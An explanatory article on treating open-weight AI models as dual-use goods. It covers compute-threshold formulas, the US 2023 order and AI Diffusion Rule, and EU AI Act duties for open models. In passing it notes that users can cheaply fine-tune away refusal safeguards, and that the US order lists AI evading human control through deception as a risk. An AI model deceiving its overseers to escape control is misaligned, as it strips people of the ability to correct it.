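# Treating frontier open-weight AI models as dual-use goods: compute thresholds, monitored release and the cost of compliance

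## Open weights, training compute and export control: the terms

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone may download, run and alter. With most of the best-known AI products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the model on computers it controls, and customers reach it over the internet. Since 2023 some governments and researchers have proposed treating the largest open-weight models as dual-use goods. In law, these are items with both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools, and a seller may need a licence to send them abroad. Many of the proposals use training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into making a model, to decide which models the rules cover.

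### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, most of them a word or part of a word. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing and gives the recipient the model.

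Under hosted access, the provider keeps the file. The user types a request, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface (an API), and the provider's computers run the model and return only the answer. With an open-weight model, the user has the file. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights don't publish the training data or training code. This difference matters little for control, since the weights are enough to run a model and to change it.

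Developers and users have good reasons to want model weights published. A hospital can run a published model without sending patient records to anyone, researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and a small team can adapt the model to a language that no large company serves. Publication is contested largely because open models are now close behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated the gap at less than a year. In cyber capabilities, a British government institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

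### What publication takes away

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can update the safety filters, cut off a user, look for patterns of abuse or switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists these powers and points out that the developer loses all of them once it publishes the weights.

Take recall first. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models, can remove a file, and that does stop many casual users. Anyone who has already downloaded it can post it somewhere else. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut, an example that appears in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). (NTIA is the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department.)

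For a related reason, the publisher of an open-weight model cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as the provider of a hosted model can. It can only release a new version, and an attacker who prefers the old one will keep using it. It also cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so it may never learn that the flaw exists.

Safeguards do not survive well either, because a user with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. This further training, called fine-tuning, takes far less computing than the original run. The user can then publish the modified model, so many others can benefit from one competent person's work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also weaken safeguards, and that a developer can release a closed model's weights later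 but cannot take back weights already released. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, co-wrote the framework, so these concerns are not confined to opponents of openness.

Size limits who can run the largest open-weight models, because they need racks of expensive chips. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of open models at the frontier is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. NTIA observes that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal takedown requests more effective. This barrier weakens as hardware prices fall, and it does not make it possible to recall copies already released.

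### From internal use to full publication

Several arrangements fall between keeping a model secret and letting the public download it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders them along a spectrum, and later reports have largely kept that scheme. The version below sorts them by who holds the weights.

| Form of release | Who has the weights | What the developer can still do |
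|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Everything |
| Hosted access for vetted users | The developer | Log, limit or stop the use of known people |
| Hosted access for the public | The developer | The same, with less knowledge of who the users are |
| Download for chosen recipients | The developer and the recipients | Enforce a contract, if it learns of a breach |
| Download for anyone | Anyone | Publish a new version |
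| Weights, code and training data for anyone | Anyone | Publish a new version |

Vetted access means that the developer checks users' identity and purpose before letting them in. Monitored release means that the developer knows who the users are and can log, limit or stop what they do. A restricted download counts as vetted access but mostly fails to meet the definition of monitored release. Solaiman considers such downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles, but she still considers the restriction a useful obstacle.

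A developer can also move down the table in steps. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms. Stability AI also tried a staged release in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version appeared.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed.

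For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's research service, explains that the 6 in the formula comes from counting operations. To process one token, each weight in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per weight. Working out how each weight should change then takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4 FLOP per weight. The formula omits computation that grows with the length of the text, so it will need refinement if training moves mainly to very long documents.

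The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The American threshold of 2023, 10^26 FLOP, is about eight times the compute that second model would need.

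"Active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each such layer and uses two per token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives it 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active. Each trillion tokens of training therefore takes about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Using the total in the formula by mistake would give 2.8 × 10^23, more than three times too much. Memory does depend on the total, because the computer must hold all 47 billion weights, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore stay further below a compute threshold than a model of the same size that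 uses all its weights, but still be awkward to run at home.

A second method estimates training compute without knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. A cluster of that size, running for sixty days at 40 per cent of top speed, would perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

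Training compute is simple to add up, but there is disagreement about what to include. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes counting only pre-training, the long first run on general text, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. That argument is weaker now that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing part of recent progress comes from training after the first run and from extra computing at the time of use. The European Commission also counts the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, including samples it discards, but leaves out the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. It accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so the true figure for the 1.2 × 10^25 model above could lie on either side of the European threshold.

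### Why regulators count it

A regulator who wants precautions in place during training, such as protection of the weights against theft, needs to know beforehand which projects require them. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer can calculate its training compute, because it must book chips and collect data months ahead and so knows both inputs to the formula. Outsiders can check the figure because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. A developer cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, since with the same methods that produces a weaker model.

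Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high enough threshold spares universities and small firms. They assumed an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. Even at that rent, a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $8 million to $25 million if training achieved 20 to 60 per cent of a chip's top speed, the range Erben and colleagues report as typical. These figures exclude staff, data and experiments. The relative burden of a rule therefore depends on whether its cost is divided by the rent for the final run or by the whole budget, and the two results can differ many times over.

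The price of reaching a fixed threshold also falls over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today will later cover smaller ones. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for danger. The case for compute thresholds rests on the work of a fairly small group of writers, and Lennart Heim is an author of all three studies on the subject cited here. The practical advantages of compute are easy to check independently, but how well it predicts harm is much less settled.

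### Dual-use goods and export licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of some forty states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on a common list of items, which each state applies through its own law. The American version is the Commerce Control List. Many entries define controlled items by a measurable property, such as how precisely a machine tool can position its cutter or how fast a computer can calculate. A compute threshold for AI models is the same kind of rule.

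The exporter of a listed item may need a licence, depending on where the item is going. Officials consider the item, destination, buyer and purpose, and may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The controls cover information as well as objects, so emailing a controlled blueprint abroad is an export. Under American law, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague has also exported it to the colleague's country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has similar protected status. This is called a deemed export. AI laboratories employ people from many countries, so a control on weights could apply inside their own offices.

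Export licensing is hard to apply to open weights because a licence normally presupposes a buyer and a destination, and a public download has neither. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and persist once the weights are released. Under the published exemption in American law, technology that its owner makes freely available to the public is generally outside export control. The rule protects textbooks, conference papers and much open-source software. If it applies to weights, a company could need a licence to send a model to one foreign laboratory but not to release it publicly. A government that wants to license open models therefore has to regulate publication itself or require a release channel that identifies recipients.

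The term "dual-use" also appears in AI policy without reference to a control list. NTIA used a presidential definition of a "dual-use foundation model": a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and carrying out automated cyberattacks. A model with safeguards can still meet the definition, which is sensible where users can remove the safeguards.

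### Which models, and what duties

Every proposal has to decide which models it covers and what their developers must then do. Debates about thresholds often conflate these two choices. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could require a one-page notice to a ministry or prohibit release.

A rule can use cost as well as compute to determine which models it covers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computing also cost more than $100 million. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Without such a provision, a rule for large models leaves unclear whether someone who makes a small change to one becomes a regulated developer.

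Duties range from notification and security for the weights, through a capability test (which measures before release what the model can do in a dangerous field), to a licence or a requirement to release the model only through a monitored channel. Heim and Koessler offer the sensible rule that cruder measures for deciding which models are covered should trigger lighter duties. They would use compute to select models for closer examination and base any restrictions on the results. A law that banned publishing models above a given number of FLOP, with no further test, would break this rule.

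Some duties also require control that the publisher of an open model no longer has. The European Commission, for example, may ask a provider to recall a model from the market. The provider of a hosted model can comply in an afternoon, but if the publisher of an open model takes down its download page, every copy already made will still work. A duty on open weights therefore has to be met before publication to be effective.

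## The American threshold of 2023 to 2025 and its exemption for published weights

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP began as an interim figure in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to decide which AI models and computing clusters companies must report, and set the threshold to apply until the department did so. Commerce kept the figure in a reporting rule it proposed in 2024 and in an export rule of January 2025, which required licences for the weights of the largest closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download.

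### The 2023 order

NTIA took its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from this order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Along with weapons and cyberattacks, the order lists the evasion of human control through deception, a concern that does not arise with machine tools.

The reporting duty used computing as a stand-in for capability, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. Integer and floating-point operations both counted, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing the number format. The duty also covered any computing cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which would take about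 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of its top speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

A company planning a model of this size had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them from theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour as an attacker would. Until the government's standards institute wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to report only those it had chosen to run. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

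The reporting duty was not a licensing requirement, because it gave officials no power to stop a release. It made no distinction between open and closed models, and a company could have published a model's weights the day after sending in its report.

### A reporting rule and a study of open weights

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, proposed a rule to make the order's stopgap permanent. Companies would have to notify the bureau each quarter if they planned, within the next six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau would then send them questions about security and testing, which they would have 30 days to answer. It expected the rule to cover very few companies and estimated that the paperwork would take a few thousand hours a year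 in total. The proposal never became a final rule.

The order had also asked for advice on open weights, which NTIA delivered in July 2024. It recommended leaving publication unrestricted for the time being and building the government's ability to judge whether that should change. Officials would collect evidence on what open models can do, compare it with indicators fixed in advance, and act if the evidence met them, for example by restricting access to some weights.

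NTIA reached this position by assessing marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It weighed that uncertain danger against clearer benefits, such as independent research and competition with the largest companies. The approach is reasonable if the indicators give enough warning. But a government cannot withdraw a published model if evidence of danger arrives later, so useful warnings have to come from closed models that are more capable than the open ones.

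### Entry 4E091

The export rule followed on January 13, 2025, a week before the change of president. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips, limiting how much computing power most countries could buy from American suppliers. It also added the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations to the Commerce Control List, as entry 4E091. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

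The bureau argued that weights are the part of a model worth guarding. An adversary can often find a model's design in public papers or work it out, but cannot produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations partly because models below it were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

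The entry's technical notes used the same formula of six operations per weight per token, and counted fine-tuning along with the first run. They were stricter than the European Commission about synthetic data, the text that one model generates to train another. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if that model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on text from a closed model that had taken 7 × 10^25 to train. The total would be at least 1.3 × 10^26, and the new weights would need an export licence. If the text had come from an open-weight model, the company could have left out the 7 × 10^25.

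### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied worldwide, and it also reached foreign companies because it covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips subject to American export law. But a broad exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, hold controlled weights in most of the world if they met the security conditions. For companies based elsewhere, the bureau would review applications with a presumption of denial.

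The rule treated the same weights very differently depending on how their developer distributed them. The table assumes an American company with a closed model that falls under 4E091.

| What the company does | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Sells hosted access to customers abroad | Nothing new |
| Stores the weights in its own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the site meets the security conditions |
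| Sends a copy to a British company | No licence, if the recipient's site meets the security conditions |
| Sends a copy to a Brazilian company | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Sends a copy to a Chinese company | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Nothing |

The rule also resolved most of the deemed-export problem inside AI laboratories. Permanent regular employees of companies based in the favoured countries could work with controlled weights without a licence, whatever their nationality.

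The security conditions were demanding. The regulations, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, required operators to keep weights on machines that no other organisation used and to limit how fast data could leave through every interface. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow and carefully reviewed API. For a two-terabyte file, the threshold was about 130 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home connection. The same conditions exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so the owner remained free to post online the same file that the data centre had to protect from slow extraction.

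### The published exemption and derivative models

That freedom came from the published exemption, which is much older than the rule. A file qualifies if it is posted on an open website without restrictions on its further distribution. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, traces the treatment of open weights in 4E091 to this exemption. The Commerce Department has at times kept categories of published material within export law, and it still controls some published encryption software and certain files for making guns.

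A note to 4E091 exempted published models and models derived from them. The entry counted all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train the model it was built on. This meant that without the exemption for derivatives, a company that lightly fine-tuned a very large open model and kept the result private would have held controlled weights, even though anyone could download nearly the same model.

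The note let a company add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations to an open model, or 25 per cent of a reference figure if that was higher. The reference figure was roughly the computing needed to match the best open model. At a reference figure of 10^26 the two limits coincide. At 4 × 10^26, a company could have added 10^26 operations of its own, as much as the whole original threshold, without creating a controlled model. (The rule's introduction gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, a discrepancy with the entry itself.)

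### A threshold that rose with the best open model

A second note also exempted some closed models, even if they exceeded 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described these as closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". The reasoning was that nobody would have a reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

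The legal test differed slightly because it compared amounts of computing. It used the number of operations, N, needed to train a model that scores as well as the best open model on a range of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer than N operations was exempt from the control, so the effective threshold was 10^26 or N, whichever was higher. To give companies certainty, the note stated that N should not fall when training methods improved.

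The invented figures below show how the threshold moves. They describe two closed models, one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and the other with 5 × 10^26.

| Event | N | Effective threshold | Closed model at 2 × 10^26 | Closed model at 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best open model is fairly weak | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A developer publishes a stronger one | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Free | Controlled |
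| Another publishes one stronger still | 8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | Free | Free |
| A new published method halves the computing needed | 8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | Free | Free |

In this example, the threshold rises eightfold without any decision by an official, and the same mechanism cannot lower it. The nationality of the open model's developer made no difference, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened American export controls by publishing a model's weights.

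The amount of computing the open model had actually used did not affect N. If its developer had a secret method and reached a high score with only 5 × 10^25 operations, N would still have been whatever the published methods required, perhaps 3 × 10^26. An open model far below the threshold could thus have raised it. The note could also have freed a closed model that was better than the best open one, if its developer had good secret methods and used slightly less computing than N. This second case is more awkward for the bureau, because its announcement promised to free weaker models and it knew that such methods existed, having given them as one reason why closed models were ahead.

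Applying the test would have required judgement, because the note did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. A company could classify its own model by relying on guidance from the bureau or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau for a ruling.

### Why Commerce exempted open weights

The bureau gave reasons for the exemption beyond the general rule on published technology. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and many leading translation applications came from small firms building on open models. Governments and independent researchers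 could examine the risks for themselves. Citing the NTIA study, the bureau wrote that it was not imposing controls "today" and that the government would keep watching.

The obvious criticism is that the exemption defeated the purpose of the control on weights. The rule was meant to keep powerful models away from hostile states, but it let a company publish such a model for every state to use, and each strong open release also freed closed models from the control. At first there was hardly anything to control, since no model, open or closed, was then thought to exceed 10^26 operations, according to *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025), in the newsletter Transformer.

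Files already in circulation cannot be controlled, and a licence requirement on them would mostly have burdened law-abiding users. The usual defence of the exemption is that an export rule therefore loses nothing by leaving published weights out. Transformer took this for granted, remarking that the bureau could not have controlled the distribution of open weights even if it had wanted to. But this doesn't settle whether a government can require a licence before the first upload, when one identifiable company still holds the only copy. The bureau's reasoning suggests it thought it could require one, because an agency that believed it had no such power would not need to weigh benefits against risks or add "for now". Whether free-speech law would allow such a requirement is a separate matter.

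Critics also overstate how attractive publication was as a way round the rule. A company that sells access to its best model would give up most of its business by posting the weights just to avoid applying for a licence. The control therefore had some effect on such companies, mainly through its security conditions. How long it would have lasted for any one model depended on how quickly open models caught up. If the gap is less than a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated, a new closed model might have spent only months under control. The bureau seems to have accepted this, as it described its aim as "staged" diffusion, with time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. The design was a coherent way to delay that spread, but it offered no protection if an open model turned out to be the dangerous one.

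### Revocation and what remains

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This also ended the reporting duty based on the rescinded order.

The AI Diffusion Rule lasted a little longer. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it was abandoning the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised both a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. Almost fifteen months later, on August 7, 2026, the government's online code of regulations still contained the exception for favoured countries, including its reference to model weights under 4E091 (eCFR,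 *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). An exporter who reads only the code could easily conclude that the control is in force.

The general exemption for published technology predates the rule and did not depend on it. The newer federal policy is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless sees the order as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools. The government also still used export law, applying it that same month in an order on two of Anthropic's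 Claude models.

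## The European Union's threshold and its duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers open-weight as well as closed models. It relieves open-source developers of some paperwork unless their model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers can publish such a model without a licence, but they must test it, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so.

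### The presumption of systemic risk

The rules apply to general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to transcribe speech or play chess does not qualify, even if its training used ten times as much compute.

A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

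Developers must estimate their training compute before the main run starts. Once they know that a model will cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the compute in FLOP and explaining how they estimated it. The Commission can therefore learn of a large open model months before anyone can download it.

A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while officials consider the case. It cannot base its argument on its own safeguards, because the Commission still considers a model a systemic risk if only its mitigations make it safe.

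### Why the relief for open-source models stops

Below the threshold, an open-source developer is exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if it is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

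The Act relieves open models of some documentation duties because an open release already provides much of the transparency the documents are meant to give. It gives them no relief from its safety duties, because the public can inspect a published model without anyone having tested whether it helps to make a weapon. Above 10^25 FLOP the documentation duties return as well, even though a large open model is no less transparent than a small one. The most likely justification is that officials checking a risk assessment need to know how the developer trained and tested the model, which the documentation covers and the weights don't show.

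To qualify for the relief, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires separate permission above a certain number of users. The Commission allows developers to verify the identity of people who download a model and still keep the relief, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But the check would cover only the first recipients, because the licence must let them pass the model on. A download restricted by destination, as export controls require, would probably not qualify.

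### Duties before and after publication

Above the threshold, the Act adds four duties. The other columns of this table follow from what a developer loses when it publishes weights.

| Duty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would | Test it, including versions with the safeguards trained away | Test its own copy |
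| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Remove dangerous training data, add safeguards or withhold the weights | Publish a safer version, while the old one stays in circulation |
| Track and report serious incidents | Report a theft or a security breach | Report what it hears from others |
| Secure the model and the machines that hold it | Guard the weights | Nothing useful for the published weights |

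An open-weight developer can meet the security duty only before release, and the same is largely true of mitigation. It can keep evaluating the model for years, but the results can affect the decision to publish only if they arrive before release. Incident reporting continues after release but is weaker, because the developer depends on victims, researchers and journalists to learn of misuse.

The Act does not adjust for this. The duties last for a model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission interprets as starting with the main training run and including every later version by the same developer.

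Most developers are likely to meet the duties through the Code of Practice, a voluntary manual that independent experts wrote over eleven months with more than 1,000 participants. Under its safety and security chapter, a company sets its risk limits in advance, measures the model against them at fixed milestones, and then decides whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop (Soder and Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025). The company must also make particular people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides that work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

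The Code's security measures concern unreleased weights, so they make sense for a company that intends to publish them. Its reporting timetable suits open models less well. According to Soder and Prović, a company sends its safety report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, when it releases the model or shortly afterwards, and by then thousands of people may already have the weights.

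### What counts as training compute

The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the main training run and later fine-tuning. Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format. A developer that starts from existing weights or merges several models also counts the compute that went into them.

Developers can leave out the compute used for tests and red-teaming, for failed experiments that only informed their staff, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. They also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is publicly available.

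For private data, counting discarded samples can greatly increase the compute total. Suppose a developer generates 100 samples with a model of the same size as the new one and keeps the best 10, the proportion in the Commission's example. Generation takes 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, or 20 for each token kept, and training on each kept token takes another 6. The usual formula would count only the training, which is less than a quarter of the total.

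Excluding a teacher model's training compute, by contrast, can keep a capable student model below the threshold. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 200 billion active parameters generated 4 trillion of those tokens, that would add 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, however much compute the teacher's training used. *The EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives such students as an example of capable models that the threshold could miss.

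### Two open models on either side

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Its main run used 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion:

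6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the threshold and Llama 3.1 405B's is nearly four times the threshold, so the 30 per cent margin of error that the Commission accepts would not move either model across it. These figures cover only the main training run, but fine-tuning and private synthetic data would have to add more than twice that compute to bring DeepSeek-V3 within the presumption.

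The Commission's guidelines give a formula that uses the total number of parameters, but only for dense models. Applying it to all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well over the threshold. A developer could train a model with 37 billion active parameters on about 45 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 FLOP. An open developer can therefore offer a very large model of this kind without taking on the safety duties, unless the Commission designates it.

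Meta does not have to comply for Llama 3.1 405B until August 2, 2027, because it published the model in July 2024 and that deadline applies to models released before August 2025. In its published answers to developers' questions, the European Commission says that later versions developed by the same company from the same main training run count as the same model. A version released in late 2026 under a new name may therefore also have until August 2027 to comply.

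### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and first offers it in the EU. Someone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

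For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used more than this to modify the model would have only the ordinary duties, and only for its own changes. But if it added 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the total including DeepSeek's own training run would pass 10^25, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

The limit for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a company could use more compute than the Act's threshold of 10^25 to modify it and normally remain outside the rules. If the original model carries systemic risk and the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25, roughly what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. A modifier that exceeds the limit for a systemic-risk model takes on all four safety duties, because the original developer could not have foreseen the new risks.

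The Commission concedes that few modifications use as much as a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold spares the many small firms that adapt open models for their own use, but it also does not cover anyone who removes a model's safeguards, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly raises systemic risk and makes the person who does it a provider. It would then have to identify that person, and it would struggle to make an anonymous uploader write risk assessments.

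### Enforcement and the response of open-weight developers

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million, so even a small laboratory that earns little from a free model could be fined up to €15 million.

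The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* With so small a unit, the Commission will have to rely heavily on what developers tell it.

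Among open-weight developers, Mistral AI signed the Code in July 2025 and Meta refused to, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that month. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. It has to show the AI Office that it complies by other adequate means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and should expect more requests for information and access. Slaughter and May point out that, under the Code's terms, even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. They advise that a company outside the Code needs good arguments ready, and that its legal position is clearly worse without them.

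A developer can also try to stay out of the European market. Putting a model on Hugging Face for download in the EU can count as placing it on the market, even if it is free, and the duties fall on the developer, not the hosting site. If the developer clearly excludes use in the EU, the file can still reach Europe, but a company that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes the provider instead. The legal duties then fall on a firm that did not train the model and may know little about how it was made.

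### How many models exceed the threshold

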